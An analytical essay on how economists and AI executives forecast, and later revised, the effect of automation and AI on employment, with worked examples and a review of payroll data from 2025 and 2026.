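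Krugman changed his mind again in March 2019. In *Don't Blame Robots for Low Wages*, Krugman (2019) described a conference where most people assumed that robots were destroying good jobs, or jobs in general, and told readers that "what everyone knows isn't true".

Much of what Krugman wrote is consistent. The 1998 essay was about the number of jobs, and most of what he wrote in 2012 was about who gets the income, so both could be right. He did reverse himself on whether the split between capital and labour mattered. In 2013 he came close to reversing himself on the demand for labour, and the 2019 column is hard to reconcile with that. American unemployment was 7.9 per cent when he wrote about robots and robber barons and 3.8 per cent when he told people to stop blaming robots. His alarm faded as the economy recovered, even though the machines had improved, so it looks like a response to the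 recession.

### Why Autor expected work to last

David Autor, who had helped build the routine-task model, did not share the alarm. DeLong (2019), in *Roboapocalypse?*, called Autor's 2015 paper "Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?" the most thoughtful discussion of whether robots threaten all employment.

Autor's main argument is that most jobs combine several tasks, and output needs all of them. If a machine takes over one task, the others become more valuable because they now limit output. Bank tellers are his best-known example. The number of American cash machines roughly quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, but the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, so branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The remaining tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling services.

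He said this depends on whether workers do the tasks that remain, whether customers buy much more when the price falls, and how easily new people can enter the occupation. Ease of entry affects pay. A surgeon whose equipment improves may earn more because training another surgeon takes many years, but a cleaner probably will not, because many people can compete for the job.

Discussing self-driving cars, Autor argued that engineers often succeed by simplifying a machine's surroundings so that it needs less judgement. The 2003 paper had already made this point, borrowing it from Herbert Simon. Google's maps reduced the judgement its cars needed, so success on mapped roads does not show that the cars would succeed everywhere. That limit is less reassuring as more roads are mapped.

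The weak point in Autor's argument is the assumption that some of the tasks in a job stay human. In his example, bank tellers kept their jobs because cash machines could not sell mortgages. If software can sell them, branches that are cheaper to run no longer create work for tellers.

### The Chicago panel

In 2014 the University of Chicago, which regularly polls leading American economists, asked them whether automation had historically reduced employment in the United States. Of the 45 economists listed in the Kent Clark Center's *Robots*, 34 agreed or strongly agreed that it had not, three were uncertain and one, Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley, disagreed. The others gave no opinion or did not answer. Nancy Stokey of Chicago remarked that if automation had been destroying jobs for two centuries, "almost no one would be working anymore". Autor strongly agreed that automation had not reduced employment,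 but added that it could do so for a time.

The same economists largely agreed about past job numbers but split on pay. Fifteen agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason why median wages had stagnated over the previous decade, nine disagreed and 13 were uncertain.

In 2017 the Kent Clark Center asked whether robots and artificial intelligence were likely to increase substantially the number of long-term unemployed people in advanced countries if labour market institutions and job training stayed as they were. The economists' comments varied. Jonathan Levin of Stanford wrote "Yes, with significant uncertainty." Autor had not yet seen evidence that this time was different. José Scheinkman of Columbia expected any increase to be fairly short-lived, and Robert Shimer of Chicago thought that wages and participation would fall for some workers but unemployment would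 not rise.

A second question asked whether the gains could be large enough to compensate the losers, as they are in the worked example above. The comments mostly focused on the word "could". Angus Deaton, Richard Schmalensee and Autor all doubted that anyone would actually compensate the losers.

These two polls do not show the profession changing its mind. An economist could have agreed with both statements without contradiction, because the first was about employment in the past and the second was about long spells without work in the future.

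### Counting what robots did

By 2017 one panellist, Daron Acemoglu of MIT, had new evidence. He commented that recent research found "negative employment effects from industrial robots". Much of that research was his own work with Pascual Restrepo, in the paper "Robots and Jobs".

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated exposure from the local mix of industries. A zone where many people made cars counted as much more exposed than one full of hospitals, because car makers bought the most robots. American firms might have bought robots because their industries were already in trouble, and that trouble, rather than the robots, could then explain lost jobs. The economists therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe, which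 an American slump would not have caused.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one extra robot per thousand workers in a US commuting zone lowered the share of its population in work by about 0.4 percentage points, and wages by nearly 0.8 per cent, compared with other zones. In a zone with 100,000 adults, of whom 60,000 work, that is 60 more robots and about 400 fewer jobs, or between six and seven jobs per robot.

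The national effect is smaller than the local one, because people elsewhere buy the cheaper goods and spend what they save. With this included, the estimated loss from each additional robot per thousand workers is about 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.4 per cent of wages. American industry added roughly one robot per thousand workers over the period, so the total loss comes to about 400,000 jobs. The national figure is less certain than the local one, because comparing zones cannot measure it directly and an economic model is needed to estimate the spending that crosses zone boundaries.

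Economists had long accepted that machines displace particular workers, but these estimates changed the argument by providing evidence that new jobs had not made up the loss in the places affected, even after more than a decade. Michael Greenstone of Chicago cited the work when he said in the 2017 poll that adjustment could take a long time. The estimates did not support a forecast of mass unemployment, since 400,000 jobs is well under 1 per cent of American employment. In Germany, however, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that robots reduced manufacturing jobs but that new service jobs offset the loss.

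In 2014 Acemoglu agreed, with a confidence of nine out of ten, that automation had not historically reduced American employment. His later finding concerns one kind of machine over 17 years. Both can be true, so he added to his view without reversing it.

### How the 47 per cent was made

In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. No other number from this period spread as widely. By November 2020 more than 6,800 works had cited it, and researchers had applied the method to countries from Finland to South Africa. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) criticised the estimate in detail.

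Frey and Osborne began with 702 occupations in an American government database. They picked 70 of these. At an Oxford workshop, they and a group of machine-learning experts judged whether each could be fully automated, given enough data. They labelled 37 as automatable, including accountants, taxi drivers, cashiers and dishwashers. The other 33 included surgeons, clergy, waiters and economists.

Next, Frey and Osborne chose nine job characteristics to represent what was hard to automate. Three concerned perception and handling objects (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and working in cramped spaces), two concerned creativity (originality and knowledge of fine arts) and four concerned dealing with people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). They trained a statistical model to relate these characteristics to the 70 labels, then used it to estimate the probability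 that each of the 702 occupations was automatable. Finally, they counted the workers in occupations that scored 0.7 or more.

The 47 per cent is therefore the share of workers in occupations above a line. The position of the line was a choice, and Coelli and Borland recalculated the share for other choices, using employees only:

| Cut-off | Workers in "high-risk" occupations |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% |
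| 0.6 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 17% |

The labels are a bigger problem. The experts based them on a quick look at each job description, and nobody explained how they settled disagreements. Accountants interview staff and advise managers, so it is hard to see how the group concluded in 2013 that a machine could do all of it. Handel adds that the study had no outside check, since the model only learned to reproduce its makers' opinions. The prediction for grounds maintenance workers seemed to imply that their number would fall from a million to 50,000, but Handel quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that "zero" robots were doing that work.

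The results also contradict Frey and Osborne's theory that dexterity is an obstacle to machines, because the occupations that need the most dexterity came out with higher probabilities of automation. Coelli and Borland found the same pattern with simpler statistical models, so they attributed it to the labels. A true obstacle should also be enough on its own to prevent automation, so if a job needs delicate handiwork that machines cannot do, its other tasks should not matter.

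Frey and Osborne guarded against the most common misreading by writing that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". But they also wrote that high-probability occupations were likely to be automated "relatively soon", and newspapers understandably emphasised that statement.

### Testing the figure

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with changes in employment in 701 occupations between 2013 and 2018. They asked whether the occupations rated most at risk had grown more slowly than the others. They did not test whether 47 per cent of jobs had gone, which would have been unfair halfway through the forecast period.

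High-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 per cent over the five years, against 10.9 per cent for the rest, but that gap could be due to chance. Across the full set of probabilities, moving from 0 to 1 was associated with 6.6 percentage points less growth, a result unlikely to be due to chance. Once Coelli and Borland sorted occupations into the routine and non-routine groups of the 2003 model, however, the difference shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The 2003 groups still predicted growth, with routine office and sales jobs growing by about 1 per cent and the other groups by 11 or 12 per cent.

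Frey and Osborne rated personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people at home, as at high risk of automation. The number of aides nevertheless rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million in five years.

The routine-task model, which had misjudged driving, forecast employment better than a study designed to correct it. The test covered only five years of a long economic expansion, when most occupations grow, and it provides little evidence about machines that arrived later. In Handel's comparison, BLS's ordinary projections also predicted changes in the size of the risk groups over eight years better than Frey and Osborne did. Handel works for BLS, but his explanation is sensible. BLS distinguishes between what is technically feasible, what firms have introduced and how widely it has spread, and it does not project effects on employment from feasibility alone.

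Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn produced a rival estimate that became almost as well known. They argued that people in the same occupation do different tasks, so bookkeepers, for example, are not all equally replaceable. Using a survey in which individual workers reported their tasks, they linked those tasks to Frey and Osborne's probabilities and estimated that only 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk.

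Coelli and Borland think most of the gap between the 47 and 9 per cent figures comes from the survey's coarse occupation groups, not from looking at tasks instead of occupations. The survey sorts workers into just 39 broad groups, which blurs real differences between occupations. The 9 per cent figure also relies on the Oxford labels, and it is a second exposure score rather than a better forecast of job losses.

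Frey and Osborne revised their view of what machines can do in "Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal" (2023). They thought generative AI had weakened some of the obstacles to automation they had listed ten years earlier, especially in creative work and on-screen social exchanges. They expected work that depends on meeting people in person to remain hard to replace. Their revision leaves open how many people will lose their jobs.

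### Hinton and the radiologists

Technologists have made similar forecasts with more confidence. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that such networks would outperform radiologists at reading medical scans within five years, or perhaps ten.

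Software became very good at finding particular abnormalities on scans, and hospitals bought a lot of it, but demand for radiologists still grew. In 2025 American hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in radiology, a record, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, talk to patients, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. Hospitals had also been ordering more scans.

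Hinton made the opposite mistake to Levy and Murnane. They underestimated what a machine could do but were right for years about drivers' jobs, whereas he was broadly right about what software could learn to recognise in images but wrong about radiologists' jobs. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so if the country had followed his advice and stopped training them in 2016, it would have been short of radiologists from about 2021. In 2025 Hinton told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

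## Who changed their minds about AI and jobs, 2022–2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists and the heads of AI companies began forecasting AI's effect on office work as a whole, and by 2026 several had revised their forecasts. Economists had mostly doubted that AI would soon affect employment much, but some grew more worried. Some executives who had predicted heavy job losses grew calmer.

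If a speaker's new statement about AI and jobs gives a different number, date or condition, their forecast has probably changed. If only the wording is different, and the new wording suits their business, they have more likely changed just how they present the forecast.

| Who | Earlier view | Later view | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Imas, economist | Late 2022: ChatGPT is important but too unreliable for most professional work | From late 2024: AI may matter as much as the Industrial Revolution | An OpenAI model that could reason |
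| Molly Kinder, policy researcher | Before ChatGPT: computers make knowledge workers more productive and more in demand | April 2026: AI can do the basic research she used to hire students for | Using coding tools and AI agents |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | June 2025: many jobs will go, and people will find new things to do | May 2026: AI has eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he expected | The missing job losses, and letting AI answer his messages |
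| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | May 2025: unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years | May 2026: the tasks left to people expand to fill the job. June 2026: lasting job loss is a "decent possibility" | Arguments by Imas and another economist, Torsten Slok |
| Erik Brynjolfsson, economist | July 2026: a "tsunami" is coming | August 2026: unemployment in 2030 will look unremarkable | Updated payroll data and faster productivity growth |
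| Goldman Sachs | August 2025: AI could displace 6–7% of workers | June 2026: about 9% | A new estimate on the same productivity assumption |
| Daron Acemoglu, economist | 2024: AI will replace at most 5% of human work in ten years | 2026: the same | No change |

Goldman's is the only entry in which one number replaced another.

### Imas, Kinder and the new tools

Alex Imas, then at the University of Chicago, told The New York Times how he changed his mind, in an article the Oman Observer reprinted as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026). He had been "on the more skeptical side" when ChatGPT appeared, because it made too many mistakes for most professional work. In late 2024 OpenAI released a model that worked through a question step by step before answering, which made it more reliable and able to handle more kinds of problems. Imas called this "a paradigm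 shift" and began to think that AI might be as big as the Industrial Revolution, or bigger.

Imas changed his mind about how much AI matters, but his forecast for jobs depends on how fast it spreads. If it spreads slowly, he expects employment to adjust and new roles to appear, with familiar kinds of disruption. If it spreads fast, he says, "you can get really wacky things".

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has since hired Imas as its "director of AGI economics" (O'Donnell, 2026, *Nobel prize-winning economist remains skeptical of AI claims*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across nearly all mental work. Google announced the appointment in May 2026, about eighteen months after the model that Imas named as his signal, so if he remembers the timing correctly, the job does not explain his change of mind. But he now works for a company that sells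 AI, which matters for anything he forecasts from now on.

Molly Kinder, who studied AI and work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, changed her mind more recently. In the months before April 2026 she tried Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, and the new AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. She realised she no longer needed to hire students and recent graduates for basic research, work she had done herself early in her career. Her rule of thumb was that anyone who could do their job "locked in a closet with a computer" would eventually be in trouble.

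Kinder's evidence is stronger than a demonstration because she was also the employer and could see the effect on her own hiring, but it comes from one small team. In the same article Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, complained that such conversations dwell too much on what the technology can do. She gave the example of hospitals, many of which kept paper records for decades after they could have digitised them.

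By June, Kinder was arguing against both extremes. In Platformer's interview *How to help knowledge workers who lose their jobs to AI*, she described a "messy middle" that might last for decades, in which most jobs survive but losses fall heavily on well-paid office work. She did not think the country was heading into a jobs apocalypse "right now", which is compatible with her April comments because those concerned particular kinds of job and set no date. She was also leaving Brookings to start an organisation devoted to the problems of the transition. The organisation would have more to do if those problems were large, but she had reached her conclusion before announcing it.

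### The open letter of July 2026

Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania expressed a common view that spring. He did not think AI had affected the labour market yet, "but I think it's coming." On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed "We Must Act Now", a letter with a similar view. The signatories wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They named large-scale job displacement as a possible risk and higher living standards as a possible gain, and called for research and institutions to steer AI towards complementing people.

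Brynjolfsson, who helped organise the letter, told The New York Times that there had been "a notable change in the profession" (quoted in Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*). The signatories give him some support, since they include Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, two MIT economists known as AI sceptics. But the letter is poor evidence that anyone's forecast changed, because its predictions are hedged with "may" and "could". An economist who put the chance of large-scale displacement at 5 per cent could sign it as honestly as one who put it at 60 per cent.

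The signatories' explanations differ. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), the organisers' announcement, quotes Tom Cunningham, another organiser, comparing the situation to "driving in the fog". Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist and also an organiser, was more definite, saying that societies might have only a few years to adapt to AI, compared with decades for steam and electricity. He had long held that view, so signing the letter did not mark a change of mind. Acemoglu signed because he wanted the industry to change direction. According to Axios, he wrote on X that its pursuit of AGI was effectively a plan to displace people from meaningful work.

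Some signatories also work for companies that sell AI. Korinek was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic, and ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) mentions executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their interests are mixed, because a warning of enormous change advertises the product's power but also invites regulation.

### Altman's admission

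Sam Altman told a bank's conference in Sydney by video in May 2026 that he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and said he was "delighted to be wrong about this."

Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, compares this with Altman's remarks on his brother's podcast in June 2025. Altman said then that "a lot of jobs will go away", but also that people had always been good at finding new things to do and that he did not believe this would ever run out. Both predictions could still come true. He was wrong about the timing, though he had apparently not given a public figure for it. He has not withdrawn the warning, saying of the risk that "it still may" materialise.

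Altman gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that the job losses had not appeared, which is the right kind of evidence for a forecast about jobs. The second was that, after letting AI answer his Slack messages and email, he went back to answering them himself because he cared about dealing with people. His experience is weak evidence about entry-level work, because people who write to the head of OpenAI want a reply from him, while customers with billing queries seldom mind who answers.

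He had been moving in this direction for some months. Earlier in 2026, he accused some companies of "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, though he also thought AI was displacing some workers (Rogelberg, 2026).

The economist David Autor, who had long expected human work to last, gave The Wall Street Journal two possible explanations for technology executives' change of tone, according to ifeng's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's report. The executives may have noticed that the labour market was changing more slowly than they had expected, or they may have realised that telling people your product will wreck the economy is bad for business. OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to go public that year, each at a valuation of about a trillion dollars.

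Both may be true of Altman. Chief executives in general, most of whom buy AI rather than sell it, changed their expectations in the same way, which is some evidence that the shift was real. In surveys by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share who expected investment in AI to lead to large job cuts fell from about 46 per cent in January 2025 to 20 per cent in May 2026. A commercial motive also does not make Altman's admission false, and other people could check what he admitted.

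### Amodei's softer wording

In May 2025, Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. He was still warning about work in January 2026, when he described AI in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" as a general substitute for human labour that might create a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people.

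Then, on 5 May 2026, Amodei appeared beside Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase at an Anthropic briefing on financial services in New York. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Amodei borrowed an argument from Imas and from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. If AI automates 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. He also invoked the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century British economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Applied to jobs, the paradox describes a productivity effect that outweighs the displacement effect.

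An effect that large requires customers to buy far more. If each worker produces ten times as much, a firm with 100 workers keeps them all only if it sells ten times as much. Suppose labour is half of the firm's costs. Automating 90 per cent of the work cuts the price by 45 per cent, so customers who spend the same amount as before buy about 1.8 times as much, and the firm needs 18 workers. For the firm to keep the other 82, customers would have to spend five and a half times as much as they did before the price fell.

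Amodei himself added a warning that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy in strange ways. A month later, in June 2026, he made that warning his main point in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He denied being a "prophet of doom" and wrote that Anthropic tried to help its customers do more with the staff they had. But he saw a "decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and enduring job loss whatever anyone did, perhaps because of the way it replicates human thinking. A footnote refers readers to the January essay for reasons the Jevons paradox might fail to protect workers when technology moves this quickly.

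That footnote is the best evidence on which explanation fits. Amodei set out his doubts about the Jevons paradox four months before he used it to reassure an audience of bankers and journalists, and he raised those doubts again a month afterwards. His forecast seems to have stayed much the same while his emphasis changed with the audience. Lichtenberg also suggests a motive, since Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon and faced uncertainty about regulation.

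The forecast did become vaguer. "Decent possibility" is harder to score than "10 to 20 per cent", and Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) does not estimate the size of the displacement. Amodei's original window runs until May 2030, so it is too early to call the figure wrong.

In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, treats this as a rebuttal of Amodei. McCrory's forecast makes the early part of Amodei's range look unlikely, but it ends in mid-2027, and unemployment could stay low until then and still reach 10 per cent by 2030. McCrory and Amodei both work for Anthropic, which sells AI, so their employer cannot explain why one sounds calm and the other alarmed.

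### Brynjolfsson's unremarkable unemployment rate

In an August 2026 interview with The Washington Post, Erik Brynjolfsson, who now directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, predicted that by 2030 AI would be enormously more capable, productivity would be growing faster, and unemployment would look "unremarkable", somewhere within its historical range. Slashdot quoted the interview at length under the headline *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), which, read alone, gives the impression that he had once thought an apocalypse likely.

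He did not reverse himself, because his earlier statements were about other things and could all come true alongside an ordinary unemployment rate in 2030. In 2011 he and Andrew McAfee warned that many workers would lose out. In April 2026 he said that AI's productivity gains would not take decades to arrive, as those of earlier technologies sometimes had. In July he used the metaphor of a "tsunami" but gave no unemployment rate. In the same interview he repeated that "we must act now".

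He did have a new signal from the revised study of payroll records that his laboratory published on 12 August. Its title began "No Widespread Displacement" and, in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's listing, went on to report that the employment gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI had widened to 19 per cent. The two findings are compatible because the group is small. If, to use invented numbers, young people in the most exposed jobs made up 2 per cent of the workforce, and a fifth of them lost their jobs and found nothing else, total employment would fall by 0.4 per cent, which is easy to miss in a national figure.

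Brynjolfsson also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workhelix, which advises businesses on using AI. But he has long argued that firms should use AI to extend what people can do, which makes it less likely that he changed his message in August to please clients.

### Goldman's figure goes from 6–7 to 9 per cent

Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, economists at Goldman Sachs, estimated in August 2025 that AI could displace 6 to 7 per cent of American workers if firms adopted it widely, with a range of 3 to 14 per cent. By June 2026 Briggs had raised the estimate to about 9 per cent, or 15 million workers over a decade. Both estimates assume the same 15 per cent gain in productivity (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

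Since that assumption did not change, the increase must come from the estimated effect of productivity on jobs. In 2025 Goldman expected each percentage point of extra productivity to displace a little over 0.4 per cent of workers, and in 2026 it expected 0.6 per cent. The new figure is well within the old range, so this is an ordinary revision rather than a reversal.

Briggs changed his wording between June and October but kept the 9 per cent figure. In June he spoke of workers who would be "reallocated to new positions". In a note published in October he wrote of workers "displaced during the AI transition", and added that slower hiring could hold employment down by another 3 per cent. The new verb changed his message, although both verbs can apply to the same worker, such as one whom a bank dismisses in March and an insurer hires in September.

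Neither word specifies an unemployment rate. Fifteen million job losses over ten years would be 1.5 million a year, or about 0.9 per cent of the workforce. If each worker took six months to find another job, about 750,000 would be out of work at any one time, adding less than half a percentage point to the unemployment rate. The effect would be temporarily larger if the losses came in bursts, and Briggs expects most of them to come in recessions.

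Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, had publicly argued since at least late 2025 that fears of an AI jobs crisis were overblown. Briggs raised his estimate anyway, and in October he kept it there although public alarm had faded since the spring, so the higher figure is hard to explain as a matter of presentation.

### Why Acemoglu kept his 5 per cent

Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would replace no more than 5 per cent of the work people do over the next ten years. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that Acemoglu was still giving that figure in June 2026, along with gains of about 0.55 per cent in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) and 1 to 1.5 per cent in GDP.

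He explained the 5 per cent in a July 2026 essay, available in Chinese translation as Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He expected that by the end of the 2020s AI would be able to automate simple office and cognitive tasks, which make up about 20 per cent of the work in the American economy. Judging by the spread of electricity, computers and earlier computer vision, he assumed that firms would automate only about a quarter of that work within ten years, which gives 5 per cent. He thought harder office work would take longer because it needs judgement and social skill, and physical work longer still because flexible robots were not ready.

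Acemoglu's main argument is that new technologies are adopted slowly. He points out that electric power stations were running in New York and London by 1881, but only about half of factories and homes used electricity by the 1920s. He also cites Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program he began using in 1997, as one of its early users, because of a repetitive strain injury. It was already about 95 per cent accurate, and he expected it to improve rapidly. The Belgian company that bought its developer in 2000 went bankrupt within months, and later owners turned towards medical and business customers. The underlying technology improved, but by his account dictation on a personal computer is now only slightly better than it was in 1997.

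He sees the same gap in AI. He told O'Donnell that nobody has yet built AI applications as easy to pick up as Word or PowerPoint. Companies increasingly pitch AI agents as able to replace several workers each. He called this pitch "a losing proposition", because a job involves many tasks and people move between them without effort. An X-ray technician, for instance, does about 30 different things, from taking patients' histories to organising archives of mammograms.

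The weak point in Acemoglu's estimate is the assumption that AI can automate 20 per cent of work. He concedes in the July essay that models have advanced much faster than he and many others expected, and in Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*, he praises the mathematical proofs that AI now produces. If AI can automate 30 per cent of work, the same adoption rate of a quarter gives 7.5 per cent instead of 5. To get back to 5 per cent, he would have to assume that firms adopt only a sixth of what is possible. He may believe that, since he sees little adoption outside coding, but he has not shown a calculation with both inputs changed.

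Brynjolfsson, who expects much larger gains, has said that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzle him. In *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, the economics writer Smith (2026) objects that Acemoglu simply assumes the new tasks created by AI will be harmful, such as misinformation and cybercrime. Smith gives the counter-example of software engineers, who write less code but spend more time deciding what AI should write and checking the result, and whose share of employment has been rising. The criticism does not affect the 5 per cent figure, which counts only the tasks that machines take over, but it matters for the number of jobs, because the reinstatement effect could outweigh a displacement effect of that size.

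Another economist, Joshua Gans, disputes Acemoglu's proposal to limit AI to safe uses. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) argues that this would discourage experiments and leave them to a few. His objection also has some bearing on the forecast. If useful applications are what is missing, as Acemoglu says, the number of people free to look for them will affect how quickly firms adopt AI.

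Acemoglu has changed his tone but not his estimate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘We are driving in the fog’*, reports that recent advances have made Acemoglu more worried about near-term disruption. In the Clark Center's May 2026 poll, Acemoglu wrote that AI would displace customer service workers and many others in services, though in August he noted that customer service employment had barely changed. None of this contradicts his 5 per cent estimate, which in the American workforce still represents the work of more than eight million people. He does not sell AI, but in his new book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, he argues for redirecting it towards helping workers, and that argument depends on the danger being serious but avoidable.

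### What panels of economists expected in mid-2026

In May 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which ran the polls of 2014 and 2017, asked its panel of American economists whether the use of AI over the next ten years would lead to a substantial increase in unemployment rates in advanced countries. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) reports that almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10 per cent agreed, after weighting by each economist's confidence.

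Alarm was therefore a minority view, even two months before the open letter. The large uncertain group is harder to interpret, because an economist who puts the chance at 20 per cent and one who puts it at 50 per cent might both choose "uncertain", and neither could turn out to be wrong. Eric Maskin of Harvard thought many jobs would surely disappear, but said nobody yet knew how many new ones would appear. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley wrote that past innovations had not raised unemployment, "but this time could be different."

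More of the panel took a position on pay. More than half agreed that AI would reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers within ten years, 13 per cent disagreed and 36 per cent were uncertain. Acemoglu was uncertain because he saw little evidence outside coding. He said that skilled workers who lost their jobs might adapt and take jobs from less skilled workers, in which case much of the harm would fall on people whose own work AI had not changed. Nearly 70 per cent of the panel expected AI to make the returns to education substantially less certain.

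In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists a slightly different question, whether AI would raise or lower the total number of jobs. According to Platformer, eight expected no net change, five a net loss and three a net gain. The 31 per cent who expected a net loss can't be compared directly with the Clark Center's far less gloomy result, because an economist could expect a small net loss of jobs without expecting a substantial rise in unemployment, especially if some of the people affected retire or stop looking for work. The Journal's panel was also so small that one economist's answer could move a share by six percentage points.

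## What the labour market data of 2025 and 2026 show

The economists who answered these polls had about three and a half years of employment data since ChatGPT's release. Over that time American firms hired fewer young people into the jobs most exposed to AI, but they did not dismiss exposed workers in unusual numbers. Economists still dispute how much AI contributed to the fall in hiring. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates the same year ChatGPT appeared, and higher rates also discourage hiring.

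### Young workers in exposed jobs

Most arguments about AI and entry-level work start from the records of ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues first published an analysis of these records in August 2025. The latest version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the score based on whether AI could halve the time a task takes.

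Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed jobs had 89 at the end and the others had 110. The researchers therefore put young people's employment in exposed jobs 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others. About half of that gap is a fall in employment, and the rest is growth that the exposed jobs missed.

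Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from hiring, not from firms getting rid of those they already had. The rate at which young people left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

The researchers also used Anthropic's data on whether people have its model, Claude, do a task for them or help them do it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but did not follow the same pattern in occupations where they mostly use it as an aid. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since there is little reason to expect a general slowdown in hiring to cause such a difference.

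The gap grew more slowly than the successive headline figures of 13, 16 and 19 per cent suggest. The 13 per cent figure and the 16 per cent in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) were adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole, while the 19 per cent comes from a simpler comparison without that adjustment. On the simpler measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in about a year.

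The study's chief weakness is that ADP's customers are unrepresentative of the economy, with few very small firms and a large share of exposed occupations. The researchers compared their results for 2022 to 2024 with a large Census Bureau survey. In the payroll records, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs grew 13 percentage points less than in the least exposed. In the survey the gap was only 2 points, which could be chance. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its answers explain part of the discrepancy.

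### The workforce as a whole

The Budget Lab at Yale looked for signs that AI was replacing workers on a large scale. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* describes how researchers including Molly Kinder tracked the American mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Large-scale replacement should have shrunk the share of workers in highly exposed jobs, but that share stayed steady, and people from those jobs did not become a larger share of the unemployed. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it did after the arrival of office computers or the internet, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release.

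The researchers acknowledged that their method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove", and the Stanford result may be small enough to be missed. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. These exposed young workers are therefore under 6 per cent of all workers in the sample, so a 19 per cent shortfall among them comes to about 1 per cent of total employment.

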